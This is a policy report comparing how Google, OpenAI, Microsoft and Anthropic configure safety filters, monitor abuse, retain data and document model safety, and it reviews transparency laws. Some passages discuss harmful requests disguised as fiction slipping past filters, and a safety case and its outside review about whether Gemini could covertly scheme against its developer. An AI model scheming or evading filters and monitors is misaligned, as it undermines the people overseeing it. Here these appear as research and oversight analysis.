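Companies that use an API or cloud platform can change some safety filters, and the default settings depend on the provider.

The Gemini API's adjustable filters used to be on by default, blocking anything with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe, according to an older Google guide. Google's *Safety settings* lists the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models as "Off", which Google justifies by the model's "inherent safety". Google's *Safety and content filters* gives the same default for Google Cloud, but one code sample there still labels the medium threshold as the default. A developer who relies on that sample may wrongly believe a filter is running.

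Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Foundry, and starts customers with stricter settings, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*.

| Route | On by default | What a customer can change | What stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API and Google Cloud | Fixed protections only | Can turn on filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content | Blocks on child sexual abuse material and other severe harms |
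| OpenAI's API | Scans of uploaded images for child sexual abuse; checks for suspicious hacking and biology requests | Approved organisations can apply for less restricted access | The image scan |
| OpenAI models through Microsoft | Filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, at medium severity; checks for jailbreaks and copied material | Can loosen the four filters to block only high severity, and turn off the other checks | The four filters, unless Microsoft approves their removal |
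| Claude Fable, directly or through a cloud platform | Classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model | Approved organisations can use Mythos instead | The classifiers on Fable |

*Understand and configure safety settings*, Google's guide for app developers, lists fixed protections against child abuse, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons for Argon and other models. Customers can't turn these protections off in the settings, but Google can, and it gave Fairwind members a version of Argon without the cyber guardrails.

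The same Google filter can behave differently depending on where a customer sets it. The Gemini API blocks content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more severe. On Google Cloud, the default method in code uses both probability and severity, but the web console uses only probability. The same "block only high" setting could therefore give different results in code and in the console.

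Microsoft's filters also depend on the type of data. For models that interpret pictures, Microsoft checks for prompts that try to identify someone or infer sensitive traits. For image generators, it checks for requests to depict public figures. OpenAI has allowed ChatGPT to draw adult public figures since March 2025, so a request for a cartoon of a politician may work in ChatGPT but be blocked by Microsoft's filters.

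Microsoft customers can normally choose a different filter for each request, but Microsoft applies the default filter to any request that includes a picture. A medical app that relies on this choice might be able to process a typed question about a wound but have the same question blocked when the patient adds a photo.

Any Microsoft customer can loosen the four main filters, but only "managed customers" may apply to turn them off. Microsoft currently accepts no new managed customers, so a new customer cannot turn the filters off, even with a good reason.

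### Who watches for abuse, and what they keep

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft each explain in their documentation who monitors customers for abuse and what data they store.

| Route | Who monitors | What they may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Google | Prompts that need investigation, for up to 90 days |
| Argon without cyber guardrails | Google | Prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own cloud environment |
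| OpenAI's API | OpenAI | Prompts and responses, normally for up to 30 days |
| OpenAI models through Microsoft | Microsoft | Samples of suspicious prompts and responses for human review |
| Claude Fable and Mythos on Google Cloud | Google and Anthropic | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days |

Microsoft does not say how long it keeps the samples. It used to state a limit of 30 days, but Simon (2025) pointed out on Microsoft's support forum that the figure had disappeared by February 2025 (*Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

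Prompt logging is off by default for most Claude models on Google Cloud. Fable and Mythos are exceptions, and customers who use version 5 of either model must let Google share the data with Anthropic. Anthropic's 30-day rule for these models also covers its own API and Amazon's platform.

OpenAI and Microsoft have no such arrangement. Microsoft doesn't make customers' prompts available to OpenAI, which is good for privacy. But if someone splits a harmful project between OpenAI's API and Microsoft's platform, each company sees only the part done on its own service.

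Google watches some of its largest customers less closely. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default from prompt logging for most Gemini models. For the less restricted version of Argon, Google can log their prompts and analyse them automatically, but its staff have no right to read them. A government agency may reasonably refuse to let Google's employees read its security work, but human review would be a useful backup if someone stole an account.

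OpenAI can't see who uses its API customers' products, so it asks each customer to attach a code, called a safety identifier, to every user's requests. If OpenAI is confident that a user has broken its policy, it can block that user's code without affecting the customer's other users. If it detects suspicious hacking activity from a customer that hasn't set up these codes, the customer's whole organisation may temporarily lose access. That risk gives customers a strong reason to tell their users apart, but blocking a user works only if the customer also stops that person from opening a new account.

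With OpenAI's approval, customers can get zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs. OpenAI still keeps any image that its scan flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review it.

On Google Cloud, a customer has to change several settings to get zero data retention, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. By default, Gemini models cache inputs and outputs for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. If the model uses Google Search, Google stores the search queries and some context for up to three days, and the customer can't turn this off.

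Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow Google to use prompts and responses from the free version of the API to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are covered by the stricter rules for paid use even when they use the API for free.

### Age rules

Google's API terms require developers to be at least 18. They also forbid using the Gemini API in products aimed at or likely to attract people under 18, such as a homework app for schools. Google Cloud customers have separate terms.

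OpenAI allows companies to build products for minors but expects additional safeguards. Its *Under 18 API Guidance* mentions age-appropriate filters, monitoring, a way to escalate dangerous conversations and, where appropriate, age checks. A company must have zero data retention before it processes personal data from children under 13.

That last rule protects children's privacy, but it usually leaves OpenAI with no stored conversation to examine if a child comes to harm. The company running the app has to monitor conversations itself. OpenAI can audit companies and cut off those that repeatedly fail to comply. This is more useful than a ban that customers ignore, provided OpenAI carries out the audits.

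### What switching off a filter can do

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests, and a filter catches 90% of those answers. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, the model gives 200 harmful answers and the filter stops 180, so 20 get through, or 0.2% of requests. If a customer disables the filter, all 200 get through, or 2%.

The difference matters more when someone keeps trying. If each request is independent, a person who makes 100 harmful requests has about an 18% chance of getting at least one harmful answer with the filter on and about an 87% chance with it off.

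The 0.2% figure is correct only if the filter really catches 90% of the harmful answers that this model gives:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model fails})$$

The last term is the chance that the filter misses an answer the model should not have given. A developer may have measured the 90% figure on a general collection of harmful text, most of it easy to recognise. The requests that get past a well-trained model tend to be disguised, and those are harder for the filter too.

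Suppose half of the 200 harmful answers came from plain requests and half from requests disguised as fiction, and the filter catches 95% of the first group but only 60% of the second. It then misses 5 answers to plain requests and 40 to disguised ones, so the true rate is 0.45%, more than twice the original estimate. The checks on ChatGPT Images 2.0 had a milder form of this problem.

Filters also block harmless requests. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. In a million requests, it would stop 18 harmful answers and about 10,000 harmless ones. This makes Google's decision to leave its filters off easier to understand. But the calculation depends on how often the model itself fails, which Google doesn't publish, and on the product. An anonymous chat service will probably get more harmful requests than a tool for reading invoices.

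### How much control customers should have

Some customers need material that a consumer app should block. A hospital may have to process patients' descriptions of self-harm, and a content moderator has to sort through hate speech. Researchers who study online abuse need examples of it.

Elhanafy (2025), a developer writing on Microsoft's support forum, wanted an AI agent to detect and respond to signs of self-harm. The agent behaved unreliably, sometimes failing to finish its run, even with the self-harm filter at its loosest ordinary setting. The filter may have been interfering with the agent, although both were meant to protect vulnerable people.

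Customers can't fix every unwanted refusal by loosening a filter. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, 2026), a developer complains that the system refused harmless requests about booking medical appointments even after the filters for violence and self-harm had been loosened. When a Microsoft filter blocks something, it normally returns an error or a special code. This developer got a polite refusal instead, which suggests that the model's own training was responsible. Because this is a forum complaint, it can't show how common the problem is.

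The main argument against customer control is that the people at risk don't choose the settings. Someone using a chatbot on a shop's website can't see whether the shop has disabled a filter. The shop may have done so for a trivial reason, such as speed, since Microsoft estimates that its checks add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run. A provider also can't easily distinguish a hospital from someone falsely claiming to run one.

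Loosening filters is riskier when the customer has also reduced monitoring, because each safeguard might have caught abuse that the other missed. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off human review, but warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

Customers should have some control over safeguards, but the defaults should protect the users of companies that never change them. Microsoft's defaults do this better than Google's. Microsoft's approval process is also sensible in principle, but it would be much more useful if new customers could apply.

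Many professional users need a model to read harmful material but not produce it. Microsoft lets customers set filters separately for prompts and responses, so a moderation tool can accept hateful posts as input while strictly filtering its own output. The argument for letting customers control filters is weakest for edited photos of real people, because the person harmed may have no connection to the product.

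A filter can also score content without blocking it, leaving the customer to decide what to block. Google recommends this for companies that have their own moderation systems. Any Google Cloud customer can turn the adjustable filters off, but not every customer can use the score-only setting. Google should make that setting at least as widely available as the option to turn the filters off, because customers who can see the scores are more likely to notice a problem.

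### Who is responsible when a customer's product does harm

The contracts put most of the responsibility on the customer. Under the Gemini API terms, developers must choose "necessary and appropriate safety settings" and are responsible for their own use of the generated content and its use by anyone they share it with. If the model acts on a computer for them, they are solely responsible for what it does. Google may review products with looser safety settings.

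These terms also limit the argument for letting customers control safety filters. They forbid developers from using the Gemini API in clinical practice or to give medical advice, so a hospital can't cite patient care as a reason to disable the API's filters. OpenAI likewise states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, extend its legal protection for API customers to claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. Customers can lose this protection if they disable or ignore the relevant filters or safety features, and it doesn't cover beta services. Microsoft similarly requires customers to keep some filters on in certain cases to qualify for its protection against copyright claims.

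This gives companies a financial reason to leave the filters on, but mainly where copyright is concerned. The output clause doesn't mention injury, defamation or sexual deepfakes, so a company that loosens a filter on sexual content may worry more about copyright claims than about harm to the person depicted.

Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default and makes each developer responsible for deciding whether that is appropriate, including developers who may not know the filters exist. This is less fair than holding customers responsible for settings they deliberately changed, because Google chose the risky setting.

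A contract also binds only the parties to it. If a customer's app makes a fake nude of a woman who never used it, she hasn't agreed to Google's or OpenAI's terms. The law where she brings the case determines whether she can sue the app's owner, the model's developer or both, though the contract may settle which company ultimately pays.

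## What the public reports disclose and what they leave out

Customers who are responsible for choosing a model's safety settings first need to know how the model behaves. Most of what they can learn comes from the model cards, system cards and safety reports that developers write about their own products.

### Six questions about eight releases

The first table compares when each developer published its main document and what it measured. A safety rate is either the share of test requests on which a model broke the rules or the share on which it behaved safely.

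| Release | When the main document appeared | Safety rates | Results by type of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | At launch, with a fuller version when subscribers got Ultra | None; trends in words | Text, images and video, in words |
| Gemini's pictures of people | A launch post, then an explanation after the pause | None | None |
| GPT-4o | Three months after the text release, before most users had the new voice mode | Absolute | Text and speech; generated images in 2025 |
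| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three weeks after release | Changes only | Text and images; no audio or video |
| Grok's image editing | No card for the image tool | None for images | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At the announcement, with no public access | Absolute | No section on harmful image requests |
| Gemini Omni Flash | At launch | None | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At the public release, 13 days after security teams got the model | Absolute scores on some severe-risk tests | No headings for images, audio or video in the sections on misuse |

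The second table covers who tested what, and how the developer explained its decision.

| Release | What the developer tested | Outside testers | Who decided, or why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | API models without filters; Gemini Advanced with them | Took part, but Google didn't name them | An internal council reviewed the models; no published threshold |
| Gemini's pictures of people | Not specified | None named | Google explained the pause, but not the decision to launch |
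| GPT-4o | The model alone and with its added checks | METR and Apollo Research | OpenAI rated severe risk medium, below the level that bars release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mainly the model | Google named some to TIME five months after release | Google's Responsibility and Safety Council; no critical level reached |
| Grok's image editing | No published test | None named | No published reason |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mainly the model | The UK AI Security Institute, which published its own results | Anthropic limited access because of the model's hacking skills |
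| Gemini Omni Flash | Not specified | None named | A review before release, by people Google didn't name |
| Gemini 4 Argon | The model and its safeguards | Tried to break the biological safeguards | Google judged that safeguards had reduced the risk enough |

A safety report published on time can be less useful than a late one. OpenAI published GPT-4o's card late but included safety rates for both text and speech. Google DeepMind published Omni Flash's card on launch day but gave no figure for how often the model makes harmful videos. Google has mostly published on time since the 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report. Critics were right to ask for timely reports, but it is much easier to check when a report was published than how good it is.

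The amount of documentation also depends more on catastrophic risk than on how many people can use the model. Anthropic and Google wrote long reports about Mythos Preview and Argon, while xAI published no card for an image tool available to every Grok user. That tool caused the worst harm to individuals in these eight cases, though catastrophic risks do need long analysis.

Developers say more about why they held a model back than about why they released one. Anthropic explained in detail why Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public, which also publicized how capable the model was. Google was vaguer about who approves a release for Gemini 3 Pro than it had been for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind promises on its frontier safety page that its safety reports will include "the full results from our evaluations", but its report on Gemini 3 Pro does not name most outside testers.

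### Why "improved by 10%" can't be compared

Suppose two companies each announce that their new model improved safety by 10%. Company A's model used to break the rules on 30.5% of test prompts and now does so on 20.5%, a fall of ten percentage points. Company B's rate went from 2.0% to 1.8%, a relative fall of 10%. If both companies publish their rates, B's model looks more than ten times as safe as A's.

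But B's model may be no safer at all. Suppose both new models break the rules on 1% of plainly worded harmful requests and 40% of disguised ones. Half of A's test prompts are disguised, but only 2% of B's are:

$$\text{A: } 0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 20.5\%$$

$$\text{B: } 0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 40\% \approx 1.8\%$$

The two models behave identically, and the difference in their numbers comes entirely from the prompts. A's number is worse because A tests more seriously.

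To interpret a claimed improvement, readers need to know the starting rate, how difficult the prompts were and who or what judged the answers. Google's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro changed sharply when the company revised its prompts and automated grader, even though the model stayed the same.

Published benchmark results are also often incomplete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, though some of these settings may exist in documents outside the study's database. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

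Researchers who combine companies' figures inherit these gaps. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares ten models on seven indicators, but 13 of the 70 underlying values are estimates, and the rest come from tests that differ between companies.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest outside assessment of disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use.

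Seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, submitted reports on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be because 55 of the indicators were new, the researchers had made several others stricter, and the set of companies had changed. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

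The scores on risk and release are the most relevant here. They cover Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3.

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Safeguards in the model | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Release process | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Google scored best of the four on how it releases models but disclosed much less about their risks. Only four of the 13 companies published the results of pre-release risk evaluations when they released their models, and Google wasn't one of them. Only three of the 13, including Anthropic and OpenAI, published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

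The index measures openness, so a company could get a high score for thoroughly documenting a dangerous model. It also has no indicator devoted to safety results for images, audio or video, so a company could raise its score considerably without publishing the image safety results that a customer with a photo app most needs.

### Missing tests for pictures and speech

In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) checked the public cards of 14 widely used image and video generators for tests involving children, sexual content or child sexual abuse material. Five generators, including Grok Imagine, had no card. The cards for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no such tests. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and abuse material. Kale and colleagues caution that a developer may have safeguards it hasn't documented.

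Some results are missing for legal reasons. US law forbids developers to generate child sexual abuse material even to test a model, so they test related concepts or skip the test. They can still publish other evidence. For GPT-4o, OpenAI reported how often its classifier recognised realistic pictures of children, which could be tested without creating abuse material.

Safety documentation is also sparse for speech models. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 models that follow spoken instructions. Only 11 had a documented safety evaluation that specified the languages it covered, and only three of those evaluations covered languages other than English.

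The researchers then ran one test on eight models in five languages. Volunteers recorded harmful requests in their own voices, and the released set contains 26 voices. Other requests put the harmful content in text and added silence or background noise. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and the team checked its judgements against 250 answers that people had labelled.

OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 gave unsafe answers 1.1% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21.9% for Voxtral, an open model. Across all the models, the unsafe rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages. These figures are directly comparable, unlike the companies' own, because every model was given the same requests and assessed by the same judge. However, the judge is from OpenAI and may favour OpenAI's model. Savoldi and colleagues also found that in another 9.9% of cases, GPT-realtime-2 was harmless only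 because it had misunderstood the request.

A shared test can also be faulty. MSSBench, a benchmark for multimodal safety, pairs the same request with pictures of safe and unsafe situations. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) reports that a rule based only on image size predicts the correct label 82.3% of the time, but does no better than chance on a corrected set. A model could therefore score well on the original test without using what the pictures show.

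### Biological risk and a safety case

Developers publish more about severe risks, but outsiders have trouble judging that evidence too. Ho and Berg (2025) studied eight developers' tests for biological weapons risk in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had nearly reached the top score on most of the public sets. A low score on such a test is reassuring, but a high score is hard to interpret because answering questions about a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out.

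Most of the other tests came with too little detail to interpret. In one trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement over people using only the internet as a sign of significant additional risk. Those people had scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be a score of 125%. Anthropic didn't explain in its card whether scores could exceed 100%, so readers couldn't tell whether the model could reach the threshold.

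Ho and Berg counted ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found none from xAI. They concluded that these tests weren't strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards because the tests couldn't rule the danger out. xAI has since begun to report biological tests, including for Grok 4.20.

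A safety case sets out the developer's reasoning, which makes it easier to challenge than a list of scores. Google DeepMind published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The company claimed that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and used tests to argue that Gemini didn't have both.

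Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument with a method from safety engineering. They checked its definitions and logic, independently identified ways harm could occur, weighed the evidence and wrote three counterarguments.

Their best objection concerns stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company's ordinary controls had let the update through, so nobody needed to hide anything. The comparison is imperfect because this was an accident, not sabotage, but it shows that a single accepted change can do enormous damage before anyone reacts.

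The reviewers considered the tests moderate evidence that Gemini lacked expert stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence about its behaviour in real use. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. Even so, they praised Google DeepMind for publishing an argument explicit enough to criticise.

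Six people spent about one day a week for three months on such a review. Working full-time, the same team would have needed nearly three weeks, longer than the 13 days between Argon's release to security teams and its public release.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Google often cites security as a reason for withholding information. In its answers for the Transparency Index, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, it argued that detailed information about training data could help attackers with data poisoning, which means planting material for a model to learn from. That is a good reason not to list every website, but a much weaker one for withholding the total amount of data or the mix of languages. Google gave no reason for withholding those and wrote only, "We do not disclose this."

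The security argument for withholding violation rates is even weaker, because an attacker who learns that a model mishandles 3% of harmful image requests still doesn't know which requests those are.

Details of weapons tests can be dangerous to publish. Ho and Berg accept that a developer may need to withhold a grading guide that describes how to make a weapon, but they see little danger in disclosing the range of possible scores or who did the red teaming. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive passages that aren't essential to the results.

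Developers also have reason to keep test prompts private, because a model trained on them can score well without becoming safer. But they can still publish the rates, the number of prompts and a few retired examples. A developer worried about such training should also report how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies did this adequately.

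Protecting trade secrets is a plausible reason to withhold training methods and data contracts. It is a much weaker explanation for missing safety rates, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly with Google and have published such rates. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also withhold information about risks because it could help people who sue them.

A good redaction rule would protect legitimate secrets without letting developers hide unfavourable findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal for outside reviews by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive, as well as other parties' confidential information, but it could not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is a broad category, however. Barrett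 and colleagues propose that developers disclose when they withhold evidence, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, a report summarising their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

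For models the law covers, a company can no longer publish that report three weeks after release, as Google did with its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calling the release "experimental" would not change this, because deployment means making a model available to a third party for use. Even a release to selected customers can count. Whether Google needed a separate report for Gemini 4 Carbon depends partly on whether Carbon is a new or substantially modified model.

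The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sexualised pictures of real people don't fit that definition. The developer's report must list the types of output a model supports, but it doesn't have to include how often the model makes forbidden pictures.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

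The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. Providers must publish a summary of their training content. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model.

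| Law | What the public gets | What goes to authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework | Safety incidents |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Technical documentation on request; full safety framework and model reports; serious incidents |

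Regulators can therefore see details that would be dangerous to publish. But a customer choosing between two image models can't read a confidential report to the AI Office, and none of these laws requires developers to publish comparable safety rates for text, images, audio and video.

California requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework within 30 days, with a justification, and signatories to the EU code must send each update to the AI Office. Neither California nor the EU code requires the developer to list every changed commitment, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026).

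Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of companies' frameworks. He counted a change as silent if a reader of the company's own account wouldn't learn what had changed and in which direction. By that standard, 64% of the material changes were silent. If even a vague mention counted as disclosure, the figure fell to 30%. Companies had weakened or removed commitments in 75% of the changes. They were silent about 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

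An AI system did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Whatever the exact figures, publishing a marked-up copy with each revision takes little effort. Anthropic has done this for every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of the four revisions Zhu examined.
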